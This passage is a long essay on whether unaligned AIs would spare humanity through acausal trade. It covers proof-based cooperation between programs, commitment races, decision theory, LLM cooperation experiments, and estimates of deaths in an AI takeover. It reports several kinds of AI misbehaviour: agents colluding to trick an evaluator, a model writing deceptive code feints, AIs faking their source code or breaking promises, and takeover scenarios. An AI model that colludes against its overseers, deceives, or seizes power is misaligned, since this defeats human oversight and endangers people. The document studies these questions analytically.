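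Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, settles the matter. If a proof system can prove "if there is a proof of this statement, then the statement is true", it can also prove the statement itself. The argument for two FairBots, One and Two, goes like this:

1. If there is a proof that Two cooperates, One finds it and cooperates. If there is a proof that One cooperates, Two finds it and cooperates. Anyone can see this by reading their code.
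2. Suppose there is a proof that both cooperate. It yields a proof that each of them does, so by step 1 both really do cooperate.
3. Step 2 establishes that if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, there is therefore a proof that both cooperate.
4. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

A real computer can't search forever, but the result also holds for FairBots that check only proofs up to a high enough length limit. The programs can be written in different languages and even use different proof systems. cousin_it's scheme for the mad scientist's two AIs works in much the same way.

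FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, although it could safely betray them and get 3 points. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore prefer PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would betray an unconditional betrayer. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but it betrays a program that always cooperates. LaVictoire and colleagues defend this with the example of someone with a cold, who could think of the virus as "cooperating" by not mutating into something worse, but who wouldn't infect their friends in return. An AI that reasoned like PrudentBot would agree with Soares about betraying the rock.

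Proof also takes effort. If checking the other program takes even a little, a player who expects to meet FairBot does better to submit a program that cooperates without checking, since it gets the same 2 points with less effort. But once enough players stop checking, others can again gain by betraying them.

Programs could also predict each other by simulation, as long as they don't simulate each other endlessly. Caspar Oesterheld's program, discussed in the AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), avoids this with a little randomness. With a small probability, say 5%, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 levels on average, at a program that cooperates without running a simulation. Every program above it then copies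 that choice. The drawback is that the program also cooperates 5% of the time with a program that betrays it.

Real agents seldom see each other's full code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that receive only probabilities for which program the other player submitted. In its experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation, and also made cooperation more common when the more successful programs could multiply. A program that learns nothing about its opponent faces the ordinary game, where betrayal is always better. Duclaux and colleagues see the link between transparency and cooperation as a reason to limit what AIs know about one another, since AIs that are supposed to check each other's work might collude against humans.

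AIs in different worlds can't exchange code, so each has to work out the other's from what it knows about physics, history and the way people build AI. Suppose an aligned AI can work out only that the typical unaligned AI keeps its bargains. An unusual one that cheats would then get as much in return as the rest. But if all the unaligned AIs noticed this and cheated, the aligned AI would give nothing in return, so an AI whose reasoning is typical can't expect to get away with cheating. An AI with good reason to think itself unusual risks much less by cheating, unless the aligned AI can predict it in enough detail to tell it apart from the others.

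### Faked code

AIs that share a world could show each other their source code, but a commenter in the discussion under *Self-modification as a game theory problem* argued that an AI could fake any code it sent. He thought more advanced AIs would find it harder to prove what their goals were, because an AI clever enough to prove that it was trustworthy would also be clever enough to fake the proof. He had once concluded that any two sufficiently advanced agents would go to war, though he admitted that this was too strong.

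The main reply was that the AIs could build a joint successor, as Dai proposed in 2008, and hand over their resources gradually, so that cheating at any stage would help the other side. The commenter objected that cheating was still possible at the end, when both AIs are supposed to shut down at the same moment and either could fail to. He added that nearly every business deal he had known involved some cheating, of a new kind each time. Another participant answered that an AI could devise a very secure process and that humans needn't work it out in advance. That may be true, but a superintelligence would also be better at cheating, and nobody knows which skill would improve faster.

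The post argues more generally that an AI that wants to improve itself has to trust a successor that may be too complex for it to understand fully, which is much like trusting a stranger of equal ability. Unlike with a stranger, the AI can build its successor inside a test environment and see every line of its code, but reading the code doesn't always show what the program will do. If the post is right that trusting a successor and trusting a stranger are the same problem, an AI that had learned to improve itself safely would already have much of what it needs to bargain with others.

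AIs in different worlds at least can't show each other fake evidence about themselves. Each looks at the circumstances that produced the other and infers what it is like, so the main danger is a mistaken inference.

### Committing first

Proof works well for FairBots because they have only one way to cooperate. Two AIs dividing a hundred galaxies have many ways to do so, and each may try to commit to a large share before the other does. Suppose each can either stay flexible or commit to accepting no less than 90 galaxies, and both get nothing if their demands are incompatible.

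| | Second AI stays flexible | Second AI commits to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| First AI stays flexible | 50 and 50 | 10 and 90 |
| First AI commits to 90 | 90 and 10 | 0 and 0 |

This is a game of chicken. If the second AI is flexible, the first gets 90 instead of 50 by committing. If the second has already committed, the first does best to give in and get 10 rather than nothing. Each therefore has an incentive to commit before the other does.

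Knowing more can be a disadvantage in this game. An AI that looks first and finds that its rival has committed will settle for 10 galaxies. If the rival can predict that it will look and respond sensibly, the rival has a strong reason to commit. Each AI is therefore tempted to commit before learning anything about the other, which leads to the race that *The Commitment Races problem* describes. If neither can tell what the other has done, the balanced strategy is for each to commit 80% of the time. Both then commit in 64% of cases, and each can expect only 18 galaxies instead of the 50 it would get if both stayed flexible.

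A hasty commitment is also likely to be a bad one. An AI that binds itself in its first moments of thinking hasn't yet worked out what other agents want or what they would consider fair. It might commit to a demand that nobody will ever accept, or to destroying a rival's galaxies unless the rival gives in. The rival would be safe if it had already committed to ignoring threats and the first AI knew this before making its own commitment. If each had committed without knowing about the other's commitment, the first AI would destroy the galaxies. Threat-resistant rules for dividing the gains don't remove this danger, because they protect only AIs that adopt them early enough.

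Worlds that have no contact have no common timeline, so it makes little sense to ask which AI committed first. The AI that predicts its rival in detail before making its own decision gives in, even if it came into existence a million years earlier. A more intelligent AI may therefore do worse if it uses its intelligence to predict its rival before deciding.

One defence is to accept unfair offers only some of the time. Suppose an AI considers an even split of 100 galaxies fair and its rival demands 90. If the AI accepts with a probability of 55%, the rival can expect 49.5 galaxies, slightly less than it would have got by asking for 50. When the disagreement is small and honest, few deals need to fail, because the AI could accept a demand for 55 galaxies 90% of the time and still leave the rival with an expected 49.5. But the policy deters only a rival that knows about it before making its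 demand.

Secrets also make bargaining harder between AIs that can fight. One participant in the discussion of *Self-modification as a game theory problem* held that sufficiently rational agents would agree on who was likely to win a war and divide resources accordingly. Another cited the political scientist James Fearon, who concluded that rationally led states go to war mainly because they have private information or can't make binding commitments. Even if superintelligences could bind themselves, each would have a reason to hide its weaknesses and exaggerate its strength.

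The believer in bargaining suggested that the AIs could fight a war in 1% of the universe, or simulate one, and agree beforehand to accept the result. If a full war would destroy a fifth of the universe, fighting in 1% of it would destroy only 0.2%. Or one AI could claim to have a secret weapon, and the other could promise it a larger share if an inspection confirmed the claim. But even mentioning the weapon gives away some of the advantage. The AI making the promise might also have to show its code to prove that it would keep its word, which would reveal its own secrets.

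The participant who had cited Fearon suspected that secrecy bad enough to cause a war would also stop the two sides from agreeing to an inspection. He proposed testing this with a formal model in which one player privately learns how much war would harm it, then either bargains or issues an ultimatum. The players could agree to reveal information first, and the test would be whether wars still happened. He added that Fearon treats each state as a single agent, but a superintelligence might have parts with different interests, and one part could start a war that mostly harmed the others. The believer in bargaining still expected AIs to find a way to avoid war, but admitted that bargaining between AIs was very hard and that people understood almost nothing about it.

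### Would an AI pay another world?

An AI with clear goals and excellent predictions could still refuse to trade with other worlds, because an AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) and has taken over would keep everything. One commenter on *Even if we lose, we win* expected superintelligences to adopt a better decision theory because they would realise it gets them more of what they want. Another replied that a causal reasoner wouldn't become updateless, but would turn itself into what writers on LessWrong call "Son of CDT".

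Newcomb's problem shows the difference. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) notes that two principles conflict there. Taking both boxes gives the agent $1,000 more whatever the second box contains, so a causal reasoner takes both. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents that take only the second box average $990,000, while those that take both average $11,000.

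Suppose a causal AI can rewrite itself on Tuesday and will face two such predictors on Friday. One read its code on Monday, and the other will read it on Wednesday. If the AI rewrites itself to leave behind the $1,000 that Wednesday's predictor offers, that predictor will see the new code and put $1 million in the second box. The rewrite causes the predictor to add the million, so a causal reasoner approves of it. But Monday's predictor has already filled the second box or left it empty, and nothing the AI does on Tuesday can change that. So the AI rewrites itself to take one box from Wednesday's predictor and both from Monday's. An updateless AI would take only one box from each.

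After the rewrite, the AI therefore honours only bargains in which the other side's prediction depends causally on the AI's new code. It would keep promises to aliens it might meet later, if they could inspect it. It might also insure itself across branches that split off after the rewrite, because the rewrite affects what its copies do in all of them. But the branches where humans aligned their AI split off before the unaligned AI existed. No prediction in those branches depends causally on the unaligned AI's old or new code, so it would give human values nothing.

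An evidential reasoner that rewrites itself has a similar limitation. If it already knows that alignment was impossible in every branch, becoming an AI that ignores this fact would give it no evidence of a better outcome. It would have to make the change before learning this fact.

Training might directly produce an AI that reasons as the bargain needs. One participant in the discussion of *Even if we lose, we win* thought that an AI not given a formal goal would begin as a jumble of tendencies, much as humans do, and would work out its decision theory only when it made itself coherent. Another expected AIs to learn bits of good decision theory from people, who vote in large elections and keep promises that nobody can enforce. This commenter thought the AI would keep those bits as it grew more powerful, because it would see their benefit on reflection, but would not keep the bits of human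 values it had picked up.

That last step is doubtful. A causal reasoner sees no benefit in giving up resources for another world, so a tendency to do so would survive reflection only if the AI reflected from some other standpoint. Training doesn't obviously encourage this tendency either, because it strengthens behaviour that is rewarded, and no AI in another world can send a reward to a training computer. Developers could train groups of copies together and reward them for their joint results. This might teach the copies to cooperate with one another, but they might not extend that cooperation to strangers with different goals.

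Training might also produce an AI that wants the reward itself, such as a high score from its developers. Such an AI could respond to incentives from far away if it thought somebody might one day rerun its situation in a simulation and score it by different rules. Aligned AIs could then influence it much as Matolcsi's simulators would, but so could anyone else with enough computers.

One commenter thought it best to build an AI that reasons about decision theory as philosophers do, instead of judging alternative theories by the one it already has, but doubted that people understand philosophy well enough to specify that kind of reasoning. Another commenter observed that the people most likely to build an unaligned AI don't seem very interested in decision theory.

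### What current models do

Researchers have begun to test how language models, the AI systems that read and write text, reason in such situations. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and collected ten answers for each setting. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o betrayed the other player almost every time.

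Six of the nine models always betrayed the other player at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini betrayed the other player even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mainly for their own gain and rarely for the good of both players. Some reasoned evidentially, treating the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice as they did, and assuming that the other player would otherwise betray. With the points used earlier for FairBot, cooperating then earns an expected 2 points times that probability and betraying earns 1 point, so cooperating earns more points on average when the probability is above 50%. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat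 the other player's choice as something it couldn't influence, as a causal reasoner would.

The models were poor at judging whether the similarity score meant anything. When Kundu and colleagues said that it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated at high scores. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised the score as noise, and they still cooperated about a quarter and two thirds of the time, respectively, when it reached 100%. Models that reason like this could easily be misled by a false claim of similarity. Cooperation also became much harder to get with more than two players, which is discouraging for schemes that involve a billion civilisations.

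Kundu and colleagues also calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers to sets of test questions. The models mostly cooperated when the scores came from moral or personality questions, but almost always betrayed each other when the scores came from very hard exam questions, on which their answers differed a lot. Yet when the models read each other's answers and explanations and rated their similarity themselves, they gave high ratings even on the exam questions. An unaligned AI that overestimated its similarity to aligned AIs in this way might cooperate by mistake, though a superintelligence would probably notice the mistake.

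Outside the laboratory, Duclaux and colleagues point to reports on a 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. The agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some of them ended their own runs to get information for the others. That looks like a sacrifice, but the agents shared a goal, so it is little evidence of whether AIs with different goals would make sacrifices for one another.

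Other evidence comes from a set of questions about problems like Newcomb's, which Oesterheld and several colleagues released in 2024. Some test whether a model can work out what each decision theory recommends, and others test which theory its answers favour. Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models leaned more towards evidential answers. Kundu and colleagues note that Anthropic reported the same trend in 2026 when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7.

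The trend doesn't show that capable models are becoming updateless, because evidential and updateless reasoners give the same answer to nearly all the questions. Emery Cooper, who worked on the question set, listed 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully side with the evidential answer. Only two of them clearly separated ordinary evidential reasoning from updateless reasoning.

Cooper left out another 16 questions because the answers may reflect something other than decision theory. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program its user wrote will produce an agent that reasons causally instead of evidentially, and the model being tested has to say whether the assistant must warn the user. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. That counts as a causal answer, but it may only reflect a view about assistants' duties to their users.

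A model also gives up nothing by answering a quiz question. The traveller in the desert can sincerely say she will pay and then change her mind in town. A model may have learned the evidential answer from the many people who discuss Newcomb's problem online, and could abandon it once real resources were at stake. A superintelligence could also work out its own view of decision theory, whatever its predecessors said in tests.

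Language models can also read simple programs quite well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The models did worse on strategies that involve chance. A 12% error rate is far from the certainty FairBot needs, although newer models would probably do better.

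Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. After each of ten matches, a copy could read its opponent's last program and revise its own. They told some copies to score as many points as possible, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive where it helped, including by writing misleading code. Only the deceivers wrote feints into their programs, but they didn't score much better than their opponents. That is mildly encouraging for AIs that can inspect each other. But the programs were short scripts, and each copy faced an equally capable opponent. An AI inspecting a much more intelligent one would be less likely to spot a feint.

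## Would the winners pay, and what would humanity receive?

Every bargain between worlds depends on somebody in a successful world handing resources to an unaligned AI. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi says he would do this himself if he lived to see such a world. He now fears that AI will kill everyone he loves, so giving up a small fraction of the universe seems well worth it to prevent that. But by the time he could hand over the resources, he and his friends might have been safe for a million years, and giving ten planets for one might no longer appeal to him, so he wanted to bind his future self.

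### Can a promise bind a later self?

Dai replied that nothing people do today could bind them once superintelligence has arrived. In his view, Matolcsi's commitment amounts to one agent yelling at another to do something it doesn't want to do. He compared it to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, which the adult would ignore.

Matolcsi thought the adult would probably keep the vow if it covered only one hundred-millionth of the fortune, which for a billionaire is $10 worth of action figures. Dai answered that small fractions seem trivial to people now because extra money is worth less to them the more they have. A future utilitarian who fills planets with happy lives may value the last planet as much as the first, and one hundred-millionth of the reachable universe is about 15 trillion planets.

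Another participant asked how Dai could say this and also endorse updateless decision theory. An updateless winner would need no promise, because she would follow the policy that looked best before she knew she was safe. Dai said he no longer fully endorsed the theory, and that his future self would follow it only if he thought it was right at the time.

Ryan Greenblatt thought promises mattered only in a narrow range of cases. Someone who still cares about people in other worlds can pay when the time comes without having promised to. A promise matters only if she would stop caring once she was safe, and if she takes her own promise as evidence that people in luckier worlds make the same one.

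He also described a problem that a binding promise might solve. An AI gives up the most by sparing people during its takeover and just afterwards, when it may still be bad at predicting what distant winners will do. If the AI's choice doesn't depend on whether the winners will honor the bargain, they gain nothing by honoring it. One commenter suggested that a young AI would put the chance that they honor it at about half and accept anyway, since a half chance of ten planets is still worth more than one planet. But if AIs accepted on a guess like that, winners who cared only about the bargain could keep their planets.

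The commenter Buck warned that acausal trade could be dangerous and advised Matolcsi to promise only to think the scheme over later. Matolcsi worried that his future self, with nothing at stake, would think it over and decide he was a total utilitarian after all. He settled on a softer promise to remember how frightening it was not to know whether humanity would win. He also promised that, if nobody has found a serious new objection by then, he will argue for the scheme and, if necessary, spend a significant part of his own resources on it.

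### Who would want to pay?

A total utilitarian loses by giving up ten planets to save one, because the ten could hold ten times as many happy people. Soares thought the loss would be even greater. He guessed that one big universe is more than twice as good as two small ones, since two people can have more fun in the same room than in separate rooms.

The exchange looks much better to someone who doesn't want particular people to die. Matolcsi compares his moral views to factions in a parliament. His utilitarian faction doesn't care about the deal, but the factions that want his friends and their children to live hold far more than one seat in a hundred million. He thinks giving up one part in a hundred million of the universe to satisfy those factions is obviously a good deal.

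Winners who want more human lives could create them more easily in their own world. habryka wasn't sure that he would rather save people in a lost world than recreate Earth in his own. Another commenter suggested that the winners ask the unaligned AI only to kill people painlessly, and then simulate the same people themselves. So the deal makes sense mainly for someone who objects to the deaths even if copies of the victims live elsewhere. Matolcsi admitted that this preference might be incoherent, and said that such arguments had made him more sympathetic to total utilitarianism, though not enough to give up the deal.

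A small minority of people could compensate an AI from their own shares. Suppose the winners divide the universe equally among the 8 billion people now alive. Any 80 of them would then own one hundred-millionth of it, which is the most that Matolcsi thinks an AI would lose from a year's delay. If only 1% of worlds had aligned AI, compensation would take 99 times as much, or about 8,000 people's shares.

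Few people would give up everything they owned for the rescue, but if 80 million people wanted it and contributed equally, each would have to give only a ten-thousandth of her share. But the rescue is a public good, like a lighthouse, which helps every ship whether or not its owner paid. A supporter who gave a thousandth of her share alone would provide only one eight-millionth of what the rescue requires, so she might prefer to wait for others. The supporters could solve this with a joint pledge that takes effect only when enough of them have signed.

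A minority can pay for a rescue only if it controls some resources and may spend them as it likes. If everyone came to agree on total utilitarianism, or if the majority forbade the trade, there would be no rescue. Matolcsi says such a future doesn't sound very glorious to him.

### Four possible outcomes

Writers who say that an unaligned AI might "spare humanity" can mean very different things. The table separates four outcomes and gives Greenblatt's estimates of what the AI would give up in the middle two.

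| What humanity gets | What the AI gives up | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| A share of the universe, used for human values | About 1% of everything, if 1% of worlds have aligned AI | An aligned AI joins a merger, or AIs in different worlds strike the bargain Rogers describes |
| Earth, left alone | Probably well under a billionth | Winners or other civilisations pay for it, or the AI cares slightly about people |
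| Stored minds that someone else may revive | Perhaps a trillionth | Somebody wants to buy them |
| Nothing | Nothing | The winners are too few or unwilling, or the AI ignores offers from other worlds |

The first two outcomes differ enormously in size. One per cent of the reachable universe is about 150 million galaxies, whereas Matolcsi asks for one planet. An argument that the AI would leave Earth alone therefore does not give us reason to expect a share of the universe.

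Matolcsi asks for so little partly because a small request is easier to describe. To create the best possible future for humans, an AI would have to know what that was, and Soares argues that nobody knows how to specify it. Matolcsi avoids the problem by asking the AI only to leave people alone. He thinks an AI could predict that this would please him, much as it learned during training to predict which answers people would approve of. He would offer up to ten more planets for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants didn't really object to, such as ending the suffering of animals.

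Matolcsi would also give two planets to an AI that killed everyone but ran uploads, which are working digital copies of people's brains. An AI that maximizes paperclips might prefer this offer. By the table's figures, it could lose a thousand times as much by leaving Earth alone as by keeping uploads, but Matolcsi's basic reward for leaving Earth alone is only five times as large. To save people's bodies, he would have to raise that reward to make up for the delay, which he says he is willing to do.

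Soares thinks stored minds are a likelier outcome than an Earth left alone. After his argument with Matolcsi about simulations, he concluded that the scheme amounts to selling humans to aliens within the AI's reach. Such aliens could introduce themselves and offer the AI a star for the people it had conquered, so they wouldn't need to trick it with a simulation. Some might buy humans to treat them well, but he expects many others to bid for purposes of their own. He therefore predicts that if humans got a future this way, it would be weird rather than nice.

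Commenters on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* had a similar argument. One pointed out that an AI could sell stored minds to almost anybody, including collectors who wanted humans exactly as they were when the AI took over, while living people on Earth would appeal to fewer buyers. Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted to do something to people that was about as bad as killing them. The commenter replied that aliens might respect human wishes about as much as people respect the wishes of trees, which is less than they respect the wishes of dogs.

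Greenblatt counts an upload that nobody ever restarts as a death, but he thinks running uploads would take so few resources that the slightest motive to do so would be enough. Another reader expected many people, especially religious people, to fear being uploaded and traded to aliens more than death.

### What it costs an AI to spare people

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which Greenblatt wrote in September 2025, considers what would happen after unaligned AIs had seized effectively all power. He expects that if the AIs had no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industry. The AIs might boil the oceans with waste heat or take the Earth apart for materials.

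The main downside of preventing this is delay. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people physically alive would delay the AIs by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. They could build at full speed until they had enough factories to make shelters, pause while they moved people inside, and then carry on. Preserving the Earth's environment as well would take longer, but he thinks the delay would still be under three years and probably under one.

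Because the universe is expanding, a month's delay would lose the AI about one part in 60 billion of what it could reach. That is far more than the one-trillionth share from mutual insurance, though such a share might be enough to justify uploading people. Even uploading may not cause much less delay, because the AI would still have to round people up and scan them before they died, and Greenblatt later said that the two delays seemed comparable.

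An AI that was willing to wait a month for people would have little reason to keep them in shelters forever. It would lose far more from that initial delay than from giving them a whole star a few decades later, because one star is a negligible fraction of all the galaxies.

Other AIs might not wait even a month. Greenblatt mentions AIs that value the near future much more than the distant future, and rivals in an industrial race who can't agree to slow down. An AI might also care slightly about people and still fail to save them, just as human organisations often neglect things that would take little effort but matter little to them.

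### Would a slight preference be enough?

Greenblatt guessed there was an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because somebody would pay them. He thought there was about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, which left about a 70% chance that AIs would have a motive and that it would be enough.

One commenter objected that an AI that cares slightly about humans won't necessarily give them a small share of its resources. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of her money on apples. Likewise, an AI might prefer a universe with humans to an identical one without them, and still kill them to gain one more galaxy of a hundred billion stars.

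Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an agent would give up a billionth of its wealth however rich it became. He argued that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill a planet of aliens to get another galaxy. A critic answered that people care in this way because they are bad at accounting for large numbers, and that a superintelligence wouldn't have this weakness. This objection only slightly weakens the argument from trade, since a buyer can offer the AI more galaxies than it would lose.

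In a later comment, Greenblatt put the chance that AIs would care enough on their own to spare people at about 35%. If they cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for some other outcome, he thought there was a 75% chance that trade would give them enough reason to do so.

A reader who accepted the outline of the argument gave much lower figures, totaling at most 10% to 15%. The reader gave 1% to kindness that the AI had picked up in training. In the reader's view, developers who could make an AI care about real people would probably have prevented the takeover, and a failed attempt might leave an AI that simulated crude humans who praised it all day. The reader also gave 1% to trade with human winners in other branches, thinking they would be too few to offer much, and 5% to 10% to trade with aliens.

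Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic about promises an AI makes to humans. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that people evolved a sense of honour because a good reputation helped them in small groups, and that training is unlikely to give an AI the same feeling. A young AI might sincerely promise to be generous, but the superintelligence it became would decide whether to keep the promise, and might feel no more bound by it than most adults feel by what they promised at the age of four. They conclude that a superintelligence wouldn't give up even small amounts of resources to keep its word to humans.

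Dai had made nearly the same point about the winners, so both sides may have trouble binding their later selves. The AI would face this trouble because Matolcsi's scheme requires it to rewrite itself to protect people before it becomes more intelligent. Matolcsi concedes that it would basically have to solve the alignment problem first, though he would let it take as long as it needed. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that two superintelligences could make a binding deal if each could read the other's mind. Their argument therefore applies to humans bargaining directly with an AI, but much less to an aligned AI bargaining for them from another world.

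### Deaths during the takeover

Matolcsi's offer would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover. An AI that killed most of the population but left some people alive and free would lose at most eight of its ten planets. If it thought its world was as likely to be real as simulated, it would accept that loss if the killing raised its chance of conquering the real universe by even one in 10²⁰.

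Overall, Greenblatt estimated that a takeover would kill about half of all living people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. He attributed about 15 percentage points of the extinction risk to industry and another 4 to AIs that wanted to kill people or alter them beyond recognition. If industry didn't wipe everyone out, he expected the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

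Greenblatt thought the takeover might be less bloody than many people expect because human coups usually kill only a small part of a country's population. Commenters objected that coup leaders need people to rule and foreigners to trade with, whereas an AI might need neither. One feared that an AI with enough robots to rebuild would start a nuclear war, which would hurt people more than the AI, and that several competing AIs would be in more of a hurry to start one. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of humanity. He agreed that having many rogue AIs made mass deaths more likely, because it would take only one AI that stood to gain from killing people.

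### What should public warnings say?

Matolcsi thinks his argument is a strong case against the claim that AI has a more than 80% chance of killing literally everyone. He wants people either to stop making that claim or to explain where he is wrong. He was especially annoyed by people who warn parents that AI will kill their children and then say that a successful humanity would have better uses for a billionth of its resources than saving those children.

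How much the argument lowers the risk depends on whose estimates one accepts. With Greenblatt's 75% estimate for trade, the chance of rescue exceeds 20% if there is a combined chance of at least 27% that the AI cares about acausal trade and that nobody outbids the rescuers. Matolcsi's bargain hardly changes the risk if one instead accepts the reader's 1% estimate for trade with human winners.

Soares thought it was still fair to say that AIs will kill everyone, with the caveat that aliens might, in some exotic scenario, trade for copies of human minds. He compared being rescued this way to waking up in a simulation after a car crash. It could happen, but someone in a crash expects to wake up injured, if at all. He also thought it somewhat dishonest to tell people they wouldn't really die if the person who woke up somewhere else shared their genes and childhood but had split from their history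 many years earlier.

habryka complained that one could win any argument this way. Someone who was tired of hearing that AI would advance quickly could promise to run huge numbers of simulations in which it advanced slowly, and then tell everyone that they would almost certainly see slow progress. Greenblatt answered that his own claim was about the real world, where an unaligned AI might leave real people alive because of the trade.

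In a comment under Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, one writer put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions nearer to 50% than 99%. Greenblatt suggested warning people that a takeover would probably kill billions and should be avoided even if it didn't. habryka thought this wording badly understated the danger, because losing humanity's whole future is far worse than losing a few billion people. Greenblatt then agreed to add that a takeover would end humanity's control over its future. He thought someone who came to expect 25% of people to die instead of 90% should usually act in much the same way.
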